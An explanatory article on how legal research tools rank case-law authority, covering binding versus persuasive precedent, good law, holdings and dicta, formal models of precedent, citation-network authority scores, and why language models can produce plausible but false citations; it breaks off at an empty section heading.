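# Legal research tools that rank case-law authority: how they work, how they fail, and why citations must still be checked

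## Legal authority and the tools that sort it

Legal research tools are computer programs that lawyers and judges use to find past court decisions and work out how much weight each one carries. The weight matters because the United States is a common law country, where a judge facing a legal question has to consider how earlier judges answered it, and sometimes has to follow their answer even while disagreeing with it. Lawyers call such an earlier decision a precedent, and the practice of following precedents *stare decisis*, Latin for "to stand by things decided". American courts have published millions of decisions, too many to read through, so lawyers and judges search them with software. Over the years, vendors have added programs that rank, label and summarize the results, and now also draft the argument. A small drug case from Texas shows how different these jobs are.

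### A phone search in Texas

In *United States v. Spears* (2014), Judge Reed O'Connor recounted that a police officer stopped Marrico Spears in January 2014 as he drove away from the home of a known drug dealer. A search of his car turned up about $60,000 in cash and a loaded handgun. Police arrested Spears, and an officer downloaded the data on his cell phone without a warrant. The data included one photograph of money and a vacuum sealer and another of marijuana. At the trial that June, Spears objected to both pictures. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and he argued that the download was one. The government replied that police may search a person they lawfully arrest.

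O'Connor was not free to pick the better argument. The federal courts have three layers, which Wayne, Painter and Mayer (2025), in *Which Court Is Binding?*, lay out for law students: 94 district courts at the bottom, where trials take place; courts of appeals in the middle, most of them covering a region called a circuit; and the Supreme Court at the top. A court must follow the decisions of the courts above it that cover its territory, and those decisions are its binding authority. Anything else is persuasive authority, which a judge may follow if the reasoning convinces and may otherwise leave alone. (The full rules have exceptions, such as the unpublished opinions that Schafer (2018), in *Federal Law, Federal Courts and Binding and Persuasive Authority*, describes as merely persuasive in most circuits.)

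Texas is in the Fifth Circuit, which had decided *United States v. Finley* in 2007. Officers had taken a phone from Finley's pocket when they arrested him, and an agent had searched its call records and text messages. Finley argued that a phone is like a closed container and that police need a warrant to look inside. The comparison didn't help him, because earlier cases already let police open containers they find on a person they arrest, even a closed cigarette package. (A lawyer's blog post, *5th Cir.: Search incident permitted search of cellphone’s text messages*, reprints the passage.) *Finley* settled the question in O'Connor's courtroom, and the jury saw the photographs.

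Judges elsewhere had ruled the other way. *Amicus Briefs*, a page on which the Electronic Privacy Information Center describes its court filings, reports that at the time the Fourth, Fifth and Seventh Circuits allowed such searches under various standards, while courts in the First Circuit and the supreme courts of Florida and Ohio disagreed. Even if Spears had cited the Ohio decision and O'Connor had found it much better reasoned than the binding one, the photographs would still have been admitted. Ten more decisions like Ohio's would not have changed that, because nonbinding decisions do not become binding however many there are, which is a problem for any program that ranks cases by counting.

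### Good law

The jury convicted Spears on every count. Eight days after the trial ended, the Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* (2014) that police must generally get a warrant before they search the data on an arrested person's phone. From that day, *Finley* was no longer good law on phone searches. A decision is good law on a given point until a court reverses or overrules it, or a later ruling or statute supersedes it, on that point.

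Spears asked for a new trial. O'Connor agreed with him that the search had been unconstitutional, and refused anyway. Under a 2011 Supreme Court decision, *Davis v. United States*, courts do not exclude evidence when the officer reasonably relied on precedent that was binding at the time, and until *Riley*, O'Connor wrote, "*Finley* remained good law in the Fifth Circuit." (He added that the rest of the evidence was so strong that any error in admitting the photographs was harmless.)

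So one opinion can, without contradicting itself, treat *Finley* as superseded and also rely on it. By July 2014 *Finley* was wrong about the law on phone searches, but it still showed what an officer in Texas had been entitled to believe in January. Whether a case is good law depends on the date and the point it is cited for, and a single label on the whole case can't show both.

*Finley*'s decline had also started before *Riley*. O'Connor conceded that the *Finley* rule was arguably "losing steam" by early 2014. In 2011 one panel of Fifth Circuit judges had questioned whether a newer Supreme Court decision, about searching cars, undercut the rule; in 2012 another concluded that it did not. Lawyers call it negative treatment when a later court overrules, criticizes or limits a decision, declines to follow it, or distinguishes it (finds the new facts different enough that the old ruling does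 not apply). Much negative treatment leaves the decision standing, so a lawyer who looked up *Finley* in spring 2014 would have found doubts about a case that still bound every federal trial judge in Texas.

### Holding and dicta

Only the holding of *Riley*, meaning the ruling on a point of law that was necessary to decide the case, now binds every federal court. Remarks that were not necessary to the decision are dicta (singular: dictum). A text from the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, describes a dictum as persuasive authority at best. In *Judging Under the Constitution*, the appeals judge Pierre Leval (2006) explains that a proposition is dictum if the judgment and the reasoning that supports it would stand unchanged had the court taken a different view of the proposition, or none.

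In *Riley*, Roberts discussed a suspect who texts an accomplice about to set off a bomb, and indicated that such an emergency could justify searching a phone without a warrant. David Riley's case involved no bomb, and he would have won for the same reasons without the remark, so it is dictum under Leval's test. The exception for emergencies is law, but it comes from other cases, and a lawyer who needs binding authority for it should cite those. Dicta do sometimes become doctrine. Roberts notes that the power to search a person on arrest, which is at issue in all these cases, first appeared in a Supreme Court opinion in 1914 as a dictum.

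Judges disagree about what separates a holding from dictum. Tyler, in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2020), finds four different meanings of "necessary" in recent Supreme Court decisions alone. The Ninth Circuit and the state courts of Arizona, Illinois, Maryland and Minnesota don't require necessity. They treat any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case as a holding. In *Finley*, the Fifth Circuit ruled that Finley had standing, meaning the right to challenge the search, and then ruled that the search was lawful. Because Finley lost, the ruling on standing doesn't help explain the outcome, so it is dictum by Leval's test but would be a holding in the Ninth Circuit. Software that extracts "the holding" from an opinion has to use some definition, even if its developers never chose one.

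In practice, courts use the distinction between holding and dictum less than the theory suggests. Klein (2013), in *Dicta, schmicta*, found that federal courts of appeals meaningfully invoke it in about one case in 4,000 and federal district courts in about one in 2,000. Lower courts hardly ever refuse to follow a higher court's statement because it is dictum. In 2006, well before any program could write a brief, Leval had already complained of this habit. He partly blamed "the precision-guided weaponry of computer research", which lets a judge go straight to a useful sentence without carefully reading the opinion around it.

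### The parts of a citation

A citation is a compressed address. O'Connor's opinion contains this one:

*United States v. Finley*, 477 F.3d 250, 259-60 (5th Cir. 2007)

- *United States v. Finley* is the case name, made up of the parties. In a federal criminal case the United States is the prosecuting side.
- 477 is a volume number.
- F.3d is the reporter, the series of books to which the volume belongs: here the third series of the *Federal Reporter*, which prints decisions of the federal courts of appeals.
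- 250 is the page on which the decision begins.
- 259-60 is the pincite, the exact pages on which the lawyer relies.
- The parenthesis gives the court, the Fifth Circuit, and the year.

Lawyers keep to this form even when they read everything on a screen. The court's name matters because the *Federal Reporter* covers all the circuits, and a reader in Texas needs to know which one decided the case. But a citation written in 2007 looks the same after *Riley* as before it, and the page numbers don't show whether pages 259 and 260 support the sentence in the brief.

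### Four questions about any cited case

A careful lawyer has four things to find out. Does the case exist, under that name and at that place in the reporter? Does it bind the court that will read the brief? Is it still good law on the point? And does it support the point, which means that the proposition is really in the opinion, as a holding if the lawyer presents it as one, and on facts close enough to matter? A yes to one of these is very little help with the next. Here is how some citations would fare before a federal trial judge in Texas:

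| Citation, and what the lawyer cites it for | Exists? | From a court that binds this judge? | Good law on the point? | Supports the point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Finley*, at trial in June 2014, to show that police may search an arrested person's phone without a warrant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Ohio Supreme Court's decision, at the same trial, to show the opposite | Yes | No | Yes, in Ohio | Yes |
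| *Finley*, in July 2014, for the same rule as before | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Riley*, today, to show that border officers need a warrant to search a traveler's phone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by its holding |
| A case that a program made up | No | | | |

The border example is still in dispute. Officers at John F. Kennedy International Airport twice scrolled through Chinwendu Alisigwe's phone and photographed what they found. He argued that they needed a warrant. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Alisigwe* (2026), decided on September 17, rejects that argument and holds that officers at the border need no suspicion. *Riley* is a real case, it binds the Second Circuit, and it is good law. But it concerned searches on arrest, and Roberts wrote that "other case-specific exceptions may still justify a warrantless search". In another case, the *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026),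 filed in August, asks the Supreme Court to take up the question. It argues that the appeals courts are divided and that *Riley*'s reasoning compels a warrant at the border too. A lawyer may fairly cite *Riley* while arguing that its reasoning should extend to the border, but a lawyer who cites it as having already decided the question misstates the law, even if the citation itself is accurate.

### The databases and the tools

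Most American legal research uses a few large collections of decisions. Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law sell subscriptions to theirs, and the nonprofit Free Law Project runs a free one called CourtListener.

Search ranking orders results so that the decisions most likely to be useful come first. Some ranking systems use an authority score, computed from the pattern of citations between cases, which measures a case's influence and not its binding force. A citator lists the later decisions that cite a case, with labels meant to show how they treated it. Shepard's, the best known, began as printed books in 1873 and is now part of Lexis; Westlaw has KeyCite and Bloomberg Law has BCite. Lawyers use citators mainly to check whether a case is still good law.

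Newer tools use artificial intelligence to analyze and generate text. An AI research assistant takes a question in ordinary English, retrieves documents that seem relevant, and uses a language model to write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A citation checker searches a finished document, such as an opponent's brief, for citations to cases that do not exist or that do not support what the writer claims.

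### Why a language model can write a citation without looking anything up

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts the next word or fragment of a word well. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. To write, it computes how likely each possible next fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. What it has learned is stored in those numbers, mostly as patterns. It does not contain a collection of case reporters, so by itself it cannot look up a cited case.

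Legal citations are easy for a language model to generate because their format is predictable. "United States v." is followed by a surname, a number, very often "F.3d", another number, and then a circuit and a year. For a famous case like *Riley*, the right numbers occur so often in the training text that the most likely continuation is usually the true one. For an obscure case, the model may have learned little beyond the format, but it can still produce a name, volume, page, court and year that all look right. If *Finley*'s volume number were changed from 477 to 471, the citation would look just as plausible, and even experienced lawyers would have to look it up to find the error.

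Many current systems let the model search the web or a legal database before it writes, so it can work from real decisions and has much less need to supply citations from memory. But it still composes the answer fragment by fragment, and it can attach a real, correctly copied citation to a proposition that the court never adopted.

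## Working out by rule which precedents bind a court

Whether a cited case binds the court seems the easiest of the four questions to automate. *Finley* bound Judge O'Connor because of which court had decided it and when, and the citation gives both facts. A program with a table of which courts sit above which, and a date for every decision, could apply the same test to millions of cases without reading them. This works for ordinary cases, but harder ones need information that isn't in the table. Writing the rule out in full makes it easier to see what is missing.

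### The rule as mathematics

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, wrote it out. They wanted a way to check software that predicts the outcome of civil cases: if the software predicts a win for the plaintiff, do the binding precedents allow that? Their model of a court system has three parts:

- a set of courts;
- a hierarchy, H, which lists every pair of courts where the first is higher than the second;
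- a binding relation, B, which lists every pair where the first court's decisions bind the second.

In the model for common law countries, a court binds every court below it and none above it or on a separate branch. A court may also have to follow its own past decisions. In symbols, H ⊆ B ⊆ H ∪ I, where H pairs each court with the courts below it, B pairs each court with the courts it binds, and I pairs every court with itself.

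Each case in the model consists of some facts and one court. Its outcome is 1 if the plaintiff won, 0 if the defendant won, and "?" if the case is undecided. The cases are ordered in time, but two decisions from the same day, or even the same week, can count as simultaneous because neither court could have read the other's reasons. The model also records which cases are relevant to which.

The same three researchers reworked the model a year later. In the new version, by Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, an old case is a *potentially binding* precedent for a new one if

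1. a court decided it for one side or the other,
2. it is relevant to the new case,
3. it is strictly earlier, and
4. its court binds the court that has the new case.

A database of courts and dates settles conditions 3 and 4, but somebody has to supply relevance as an input. Di Florio and colleagues illustrate one common definition of relevance with lawsuits over stolen trade secrets. In one case, the plaintiff had guarded a secret but also disclosed it to outsiders, and won. In another, the plaintiff had guarded a secret that the defendant then got by deception, and lost. The product in both cases was easy to reverse-engineer, which helps the defendant. Now a plaintiff comes to court who guarded the secret, disclosed it and was deceived. This plaintiff should win, having everything the earlier winner had plus the deception. But the defendant should win too, having everything the earlier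 successful defendant had plus the disclosure. Both old cases are relevant, and they support opposite outcomes. A person had to read the opinions and list the facts that mattered before this conflict could be found.

The definition says "potentially" because there are two exceptions. The first is overruling, in which a later court with the power to do so decides a relevant case the other way. A court can overrule lower courts, and it can overrule itself if it doesn't have to follow its own decisions. The second is a decision made *per incuriam* (Latin for "through lack of care"), in which a court went against a precedent that bound it. A court may ignore its own per incuriam decisions but not those of a court above it. In the English case *Cassell v Broome*, the Court of Appeal could not disregard a House of Lords decision even if the Lords had made it per incuriam. In a 1982 case that FindLaw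 quotes, the US Supreme Court similarly said that lower federal courts must follow its precedents "no matter how misguided" their judges think them.

The exceptions interact. An overruling that was itself per incuriam doesn't count, so the case it seemed to overrule still binds. A court that didn't follow a precedent did nothing wrong if another court had already overruled that precedent. A program therefore can't label a case until it has traced the precedents behind it, and the precedents behind those.

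### Six old cases and a new one

The 2025 paper works through an example based on the civil courts of England and Wales. The Supreme Court is at the top, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and the County Courts. A new case is before the High Court, and six old ones are relevant to it:

| Case, oldest first | Court | Winner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supreme Court | Plaintiff | Out: overruled by case 3 |
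| 2 | A lower court that still binds the High Court | Plaintiff | Binds, but ranks below case 3 |
| 3 | Supreme Court | Defendant | Binds, and controls |
| 4 | High Court | Plaintiff | Out: per incuriam |
| 5 | County Court | Defendant | Out: does not bind the High Court |
| 6 | County Court | Plaintiff | Out: does not bind the High Court |

Cases 5 and 6 can be excluded by court and date alone. Case 1 is excluded because the Supreme Court, which in this model is free to depart from its own decisions, later decided a relevant case the other way. The judge may disregard case 4 because the High Court ignored case 3, which bound it, and the new case is also in the High Court. That leaves cases 2 and 3, which conflict. The model's rule for such conflicts is to follow the highest court and, within that court, the most recent decision. Case 3 therefore prevails, and the defendant wins. A simple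 count of the six cases would have favored the plaintiff by four to two.

Whether case 1 is removed depends on a single entry in B, which changed between the two papers. The 2024 paper treats the UK Supreme Court as bound by its own decisions and flags individual cases in which it was free to depart from them. The 2025 paper treats the court as not bound and drops the flag. Neither is quite right, because the court generally follows its own decisions but can depart from them, usually in a larger panel than normal. Both papers acknowledge that a yes-or-no relation is too crude here.

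### Two panels of one court

The federal courts of appeals in the United States normally hear cases in panels of three judges. Hellman's *"The Law of the Circuit" Revisited* explains that a panel's decision binds later panels unless the Supreme Court or the full court (sitting *en banc*) overrules it. Panels sometimes contradict each other anyway, often because nobody found the older case. When that happens, most of these courts follow the earliest decision, according to Duvall's *Resolving Intra-Circuit Splits in the Federal Courts of Appeal*. This is the reverse of the tie-breaker described above, which Di Florio and colleagues say US courts also use.

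The Eighth Circuit's *Darran Farmer v. FilmTec Corporation* (2026) shows the rule at work. Farmer lost an employment case before a federal trial judge in Minnesota and had 30 days to appeal. Shortly before the deadline he asked the judge for permission to seek reconsideration. The judge refused, and Farmer appealed the same day, 60 days after the judgment. A 1999 panel had held that such a request, under the same local rule, extends the time to appeal. A 2024 panel had dismissed an appeal as late because, it held, a motion to reconsider does not. The Eighth Circuit followed the 1999 panel, and Farmer's appeal was in time. (He then lost on the merits.)

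The formal model gives the right answer for the judges who heard that appeal. The 2024 panel went against a binding precedent, so its decision is per incuriam, and a court may ignore its own mistakes. But if the same question came before a trial judge in Minnesota, under the model the judge could not ignore the 2024 decision, because it comes from a higher court. The 2024 decision and the earlier precedent would both bind, the more recent one would prevail, and the judge would follow the case that the Eighth Circuit's own rule rejects.

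That is easy to fix by telling the program to pick the earliest decision for these courts, but it would need a separate entry for each court. Duvall reports that when a Ninth Circuit panel finds a true conflict, it must ask the full court to resolve it. In Florida's First District Court of Appeal, it isn't clear that panels bind later panels, and FMG Law's *The Prior Panel Rule* describes a judge there who suggests that trial courts should follow the *later* decision. The earliest-first rule is predictable and gives a panel no reason to manufacture a conflict, but Judge Niemeyer of the Fourth Circuit objected that it is arbitrary because it applies even if the first panel was mistaken or the law has since changed.

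Conflicting precedents can also have the same date. On December 13, 2012, two Eighth Circuit panels gave opposite answers to the same question about what a defendant must have known to be guilty of a sexual offense (Koopmans, 2012). The model returns both outcomes in such cases, because no rule based on dates can choose between them.

Before comparing the dates of two decisions, someone has to establish that they conflict. In *Farmer*, the judges did so by comparing the opinions. Both applied the same local rule, and the 2024 opinion never cited the 1999 one. In *United States v. Moses*, a 2022 sentencing case, Fourth Circuit judges knew which of two panels had ruled first but disagreed about whether the rulings conflicted. Judge King thought that the later panel had contradicted the earlier one. According to another opinion, the earlier panel had neither needed to explore the disputed question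 nor explored it.

### The full court, and the Supreme Court above it

A decision by the full court outranks a panel's, but the court's name is the same for both, so a program needs an extra field to tell them apart. The flag in the 2024 model would work, since it marks the cases in which a court may overrule itself. But even that field can miss a panel decision that the full court has endorsed. Under a policy that the D.C. Circuit (1996) reaffirmed, a panel may ask the full court to endorse its proposed decision, for example to resolve a conflict between earlier ones, and announce the endorsement in a footnote. Apart from that footnote, the case looks like any other panel decision.

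A harder problem arises when the Supreme Court undermines a circuit's precedent without overruling it. In *Ziglar v. Abbasi* (2017), the Court restricted the kinds of lawsuit in which people can claim damages from federal officers for violating the Constitution. Several circuits had precedents that allowed more. *Conflicts of Precedent*, a student note from the University of Virginia, compares two of these circuits. In 2019, a Sixth Circuit panel found the circuit's older cases consistent with *Abbasi* and followed them. In 2020, a D.C. Circuit panel held that *Abbasi* had superseded that circuit's older cases and did not follow them. The panels reached different results even though the hierarchy and the order of events were the same in both circuits.

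The circuits also set different thresholds. In the Eleventh Circuit, a panel may depart from an earlier one only if the new Supreme Court decision is "clearly on point". In the Ninth, according to *Appellate Procedure*, a note on a 2003 ruling, it is enough that the new decision undercuts the theory of the old one. A program could store each circuit's threshold, but a person has to judge whether a given case meets it. (Finding the later decision in the first place is a job for a citator.)

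### State law in federal court, and federal law in state court

The United States has a federal court hierarchy and one for each state, and which of them counts depends on the legal question. *PriCL* (Backes, Bendun and colleagues, 2015), a formal framework for reasoning about privacy cases, states the basic rule that state courts must follow the US Supreme Court on federal law, and federal courts must follow a state's courts on that state's law.

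The models above cannot represent this. Under H ⊆ B ⊆ H ∪ I, one court binds another only by sitting above it. A programmer would have to place the Mississippi Supreme Court above a federal appeals court to make it binding there on Mississippi law, and it would then bind the appeals court on federal law too. To prevent that, B would have to record which court binds which on what kind of question, and someone would have to read each case to determine the kind.

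Choosing a precedent by court and date alone can give the wrong answer. Casebriefs, a study aid for law students, summarizes *Mason v. American Emery Wheel Works*, in which the federal First Circuit had to apply Mississippi law. Court and date pointed to a 1928 decision by the Mississippi Supreme Court, the highest court on the question. That decision held that a manufacturer was not liable for negligence to someone who had no contract with it. The state court had never overruled it, but in a later case had remarked, in dicta, on the modern trend toward allowing such claims. The First Circuit took this as a sign that the state court would abandon the 1928 rule when it got the chance, and declined to apply it.

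State courts that face a federal question must follow the US Supreme Court, but they disagree about whether they must also follow the federal appeals court for their region. According to *Inferiority Complex* (2015), most state courts consider themselves free to disagree with that court, a few think they must follow it, two federal appeals courts have declared their decisions binding on state courts, and the Supreme Court has never squarely addressed the matter. South Carolina's courts have treated Fourth Circuit rulings as binding. A blog post, *Can State Courts Gratuitously Give Greater Force to Federal Court Precedent* (2014), considers whether a state could choose to make such rulings binding on its own courts, and finds some support in an opinion by Justice Thomas. A table of each state's practice would show whether the rulings bind its courts, wherever the practice is settled.

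A decision from another federal circuit is easier to classify, because the court's name is enough to show that it isn't binding. A dissenting judge in the Eighth Circuit's *Mader v. United States* said that a panel must keep following its own circuit's precedent even if all the other circuits disagree.

### Unpublished opinions, split courts and dicta

In 2001 the Ninth Circuit issued two rulings called *Hart v. Massanari*. In one, Kozinski (2001), in *Hart v. Massanari*, explained at length why a court of appeals may issue opinions that bind nobody in later cases. The other, also the Ninth Circuit's *Hart v. Massanari*, is a short memorandum on whether Hart was fit for light work, and it is just such an opinion. The name, the court and the year are the same, but only Kozinski's opinion is binding. The reporter settles it, since the memorandum appears in the *Federal Appendix*, a series for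 unpublished opinions. This is a case where one more piece of metadata does the whole job. (Lawyers in Kozinski's court could not normally cite such opinions at all. For those issued since 2007 that ban is gone, but they still don't bind.)

Split decisions are much harder to handle by rule. Sometimes a majority of the justices agree on who wins but not on why, and the opinion with the most support is only a plurality. Under *Marks v. United States* (1977), lower courts then look for the position of the justices who supported the result on the narrowest grounds. To find it, they have to compare several opinions, and judges often disagree about which ground is narrowest. A database records the case only as a Supreme Court decision with a date. When a court divides evenly, its decision can contain no reasoning to follow, even if it comes from the full court, the highest authority in a circuit.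 The Eighth Circuit's full-court decision in *United States of America v. Penny Jillean Christenson* (2005) lists twelve judges and upholds the trial court's judgment in one sentence because their votes were equally divided.

Dicta have no field in the database either. Under Backes and colleagues' sample rule, whether one case must agree with another depends only on the rank of the two courts and the order of the decisions. Because this would make every remark in an opinion binding, they require whoever enters a case to split it into binding and nonbinding parts first. They also point out that a program could find the parts that weren't needed for the result if someone had already written out the judge's reasoning as a tree of logical steps. Either way, someone has to interpret the opinion before the program applies the rule, and people can still disagree about what the case held. Judges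 can use that disagreement to escape an inconvenient precedent. *Conflict Minerals, the DC Circuit, and the SEC*, a commentary on a dispute over corporate disclosure, notes that panels can get around an earlier decision by describing it as dictum.

### Systems where precedents do not bind

These rules assume that courts are bound by past decisions. In Germany and France, as Backes and colleagues note, judges have no duty to follow precedent, though they often do so for consistency. The general definition in *When Precedents Clash* could represent such a country with a full hierarchy and an empty B. The federal pattern also may not fit every court in a common law country. Curtis argues in *State Court Structure and Precedent* that "lower courts follow higher courts" describes the federal system well but can mislead in the states, whose courts are structured differently.

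### What a jurisdiction filter does

The jurisdiction filter in a legal research database applies a simple version of these rules. The user picks a court or group of courts, and usually a range of dates, and the database leaves out everything else. Justia's *2011 Eighth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law* lists 1,301 opinions with their dates, docket numbers and short summaries. The Eighth Circuit sits above every federal trial judge in Minnesota. Filtering by court and year doesn't separate panel decisions from those of the full court, published opinions from unpublished ones, or holdings from dicta, and it doesn't identify which opinions are relevant.

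A filter can also remove the case that matters most. In July 2014, a search limited to Fifth Circuit opinions would have found *Finley* and left out *Riley*, the Supreme Court decision that had just superseded it. A search limited to federal courts would miss Mississippi Supreme Court decisions in a case governed by Mississippi law. The user has to know which courts' decisions are binding on the question before setting the filter.

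Some researchers want rules of this kind built into AI research assistants, which make mistakes about court hierarchy. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that searching for similar text can't establish which law was in force on a given date. He proposes that software rely on recorded official acts, such as a repeal or an express overruling, and refer the case to a person when a court seems to have overruled an earlier decision without saying so. The paper is mostly about statutes and doesn't test any system, but the hard cases above support dividing the work this way.

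Other systems use a court's rank only to move higher courts' decisions slightly up the list of results. *Legal-R1* (2026), a Chinese research assistant, weights each past case by the level of the court that decided it: 1.1 for 195 cases in the top tier, 1.05 for 3,731 in the middle and 1.0 for the other 49,351. It does not check whether a decision binds the user's court.

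## Ranking cases by how often and by whom they are cited

A court's rank is the same for every case it decides, so rank can't separate an important Supreme Court case from a forgotten one. Citations can help, because a judge who cites an earlier case has usually found it useful for the question at hand. Judges have made millions of these citations over two centuries, and most authority scores are attempts to add them up.

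### Counting citations

The simplest score is the number of later decisions that cite a case. Fowler, Johnson and colleagues (2007), in *Network Analysis and the Law*, collected the citations among all 26,681 majority opinions that the US Supreme Court issued from 1791 to 2005. On average, nine later opinions cited each one. Half had five citations or fewer, and the most cited had 355.

A raw count gives a citation from a landmark decision the same weight as one from an obscure decision. It also can't go down. *Dennis v. United States* (1951) and *Barenblatt v. United States* (1959), two Cold War cases about communists, were cited steadily until the 1970s, when the Court largely stopped citing them. Their counts have stayed high, but a score that also considered which cases had cited them began to fall in about 1973.

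### Hubs and authorities

Fowler and colleagues calculated such a score with a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg had developed for ranking web pages. Each case gets an authority score, which is high if cases with high hub scores cite it, and a hub score, which is high if it cites cases with high authority scores. A case with a high hub score is typically a long opinion that gathers the leading cases on a subject.

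Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if case i cites case j and 0 if it doesn't. Write xᵢ for the authority score of case i and yᵢ for its hub score. With ∝ meaning "is proportional to", the definitions are

xᵢ ∝ a₁ᵢy₁ + a₂ᵢy₂ + … + aₙᵢyₙ

yᵢ ∝ aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢₙxₙ

A case's authority score is proportional to the sum of the hub scores of the cases that cite it, and its hub score is proportional to the sum of the authority scores of the cases it cites. Because each score depends on the other, a computer can start by giving every case a hub score of 1, calculate the authority scores, use those to calculate new hub scores, and repeat until the proportions settle. It then scales each set of scores so that their squares add up to 1.

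(In matrix form, the authority scores are the principal eigenvector of AᵀA, where A is the table of all the aᵢⱼ. The entry in AᵀA for any two cases is the number of decisions that cite both, so a case gains from appearing alongside other much-cited cases.)

### A small network with an overruled case

Suppose that four Supreme Court decisions, D1 to D4, cite an earlier Supreme Court case, P. The first three rely on P, but D4 overrules it. D4 is also the only decision that cites Q, which is still good law.

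In the first round every hub score is 1, so P gets 4 and Q gets 1. D1, D2 and D3 cite only P, so their new hub scores are 4, while D4 cites both and gets 5. In the next round P gets 4 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 17 and Q gets 5. One round later they have 73 and 22. The ratio settles at about 3.3 to 1, which after scaling gives these scores:

| Case | Which cases cite it | Authority score | Hub score | Legal position |
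|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 0.96 | 0 | Overruled |
| Q | D4 | 0.29 | 0 | Good law |
| D4 | None yet | 0 | 0.60 | Controls |
| D1, D2, D3 | None | 0 | 0.46 each | Relied on P |

D4 is the case a lawyer needs, but its authority score is zero because nothing cites it yet. *Riley* was in the same position on the day it superseded *Finley*.

Deleting the citation in which D4 overrules P, an obvious repair, makes the ranking worse. P's score rises to 1 and Q's falls to zero, because all of Q's score came from sharing a citing case with P.

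Later citations to D4 don't reliably help either. If each later decision that cites D4 also cites P as the case it overruled, P stays ahead however many there are. If the later decisions cite D4 alone, the first four leave its score at zero, and the fifth raises it to 1 and drops P and Q to zero. This happens because the method finds the most heavily connected cluster of cases and gives a score of zero to the cases in a separate, smaller one.

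Real networks are more connected than this, so the jumps are less abrupt, but the pull toward one big cluster probably helps explain why a single area of law dominated the top Supreme Court scores in both 1955 and 2005. In 1955, 19 of the top 20 authorities involved the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. In 2005, most of the top 20 were First Amendment cases. An important tax case could rank well below both groups and still be the first case a tax lawyer should read.

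Fowler and colleagues work through a real example with five abortion cases. *Roe v. Wade* (1973), which the other four all cite, has the top authority score, 0.66. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) is the newest and scores zero, although it overruled parts of two of the others. In the full network, where 25 Supreme Court opinions cite it, *Casey* ranks above both of those but still below *Roe*. (The Supreme Court overruled *Roe* and *Casey* in 2022.)

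### What the scores predict

Fowler and colleagues tested whether the scores could predict citations. For every case and every year, they used the previous year's scores to estimate how often courts would cite the case next, allowing for its age and recent citations. A one-standard-deviation increase in the authority score raised the predicted chance of a Supreme Court citation by 51%, compared with 32% for the same increase in the raw citation count. The authority score also did better for state courts (64% against 33%), but the raw count did better for the federal courts of appeals (40% against 25%).

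This is decent evidence that the scores help predict which cases judges will go on using. It isn't evidence that the cases are good law, because a citation that rejects a case also counts as a successful prediction. Fowler and colleagues knew this. They had labels showing how each citing opinion treated the earlier case, but chose not to use them because they reasoned that a court that bothers to distinguish a precedent shows that it still matters. Another reason was that the labels would have made little difference without extra weight, since only about one citation in nine contained any substantive treatment.

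Legal experts mostly agree with the scores about which cases are important. *The authority of Supreme Court precedent* (Fowler and Jeon, 2008) uses a slightly larger network, and all ten of its top authorities appear on at least one of three published lists of major cases. One of the ten is the free speech case *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). It was missing from the 1979 edition of a standard guide to the Court and appeared in the 1997 edition, but citations up to 1979 already put it in the top ten.

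A later test was less favorable to the method. In *Examining the Evolution of Legal Precedent Through Citation Network Analysis*, Carmichael, Wudel and colleagues (2017) picked 1,000 opinions at random, ranked all the cases that existed before each one, and checked how high the cases it cited had ranked. Among Supreme Court cases, authority scores beat both raw citation counts and PageRank, the formula behind Google's original search engine. In a network of almost 960,000 federal appellate cases, they only tied with raw counts.

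Two cruder measures did better on the Supreme Court cases. The number of cases an opinion cites predicted its future citations better than the number of times courts had already cited it. Carmichael and colleagues suggest that judges may prefer opinions with a firm basis in precedent, but their data combined dissents with majority opinions, so a long list of citations may just reflect a contested case. Sorting by date, newest first, beat every score that ignored dates. Half of the Supreme Court's citations are to cases no more than about 14 years old.

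### Overruled cases tend to rank high

P's high score in the small network is typical of overruled cases. Fowler and Jeon found that Supreme Court precedents had an average authority score of 0.016 when the Court overruled them, compared with 0.004 for other cases. This makes sense because the Court has little reason to overrule a case that nobody uses.

The scores of overruled cases also didn't drop right away. Fowler and Jeon think this is because the Court keeps citing both the old case and the new one while it works out the new rule. The overruling decisions took about ten years on average to overtake the cases they had overruled. A lawyer who ranked cases by authority score during that decade would often have seen the overruled case first.

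Hub scores might help identify decisions that overrule a precedent. Fowler and Jeon found that such decisions had hub scores about five times those of other cases when they came out. Much of the difference disappeared after Fowler and Jeon controlled for the date and for features of the overruled case. D4 also has the highest hub score in the small network. But ranking by hub score would also bring up other long opinions that survey the field, most of which overrule nothing.

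### What is known about commercial search

Lawyers rarely see cases ranked by authority alone, because search results combine citations with other factors. *Case law retrieval*, a survey of the research by Locke and Zuccon (2022), reports that Westlaw employees have written that its ranking uses citations and gives some weight to the court and the user's jurisdiction. They have also described learning from records of past searches. The companies don't publish how much each factor counts or any test of how much citations improve the results. Outside the companies, the survey found only two published systems that used citation networks to rank search results, and one of them covered just 1,000 documents.

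They also describe several weaknesses any such ranking must handle. A new decision, or one on an unusual point, may have no citations at all. In a Dutch network, many of the most cited cases were about court procedure, which comes up in every kind of lawsuit. One opinion can also decide several unrelated questions. *Finley* ruled on standing as well as on phone searches, so a later opinion that cited it only on standing would still raise its score in a search about phones. LexisNexis researchers have proposed a tool that follows citations one topic at a time, but it helps users explore from a case they have already found and doesn't rank search results.

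### The same search in six databases

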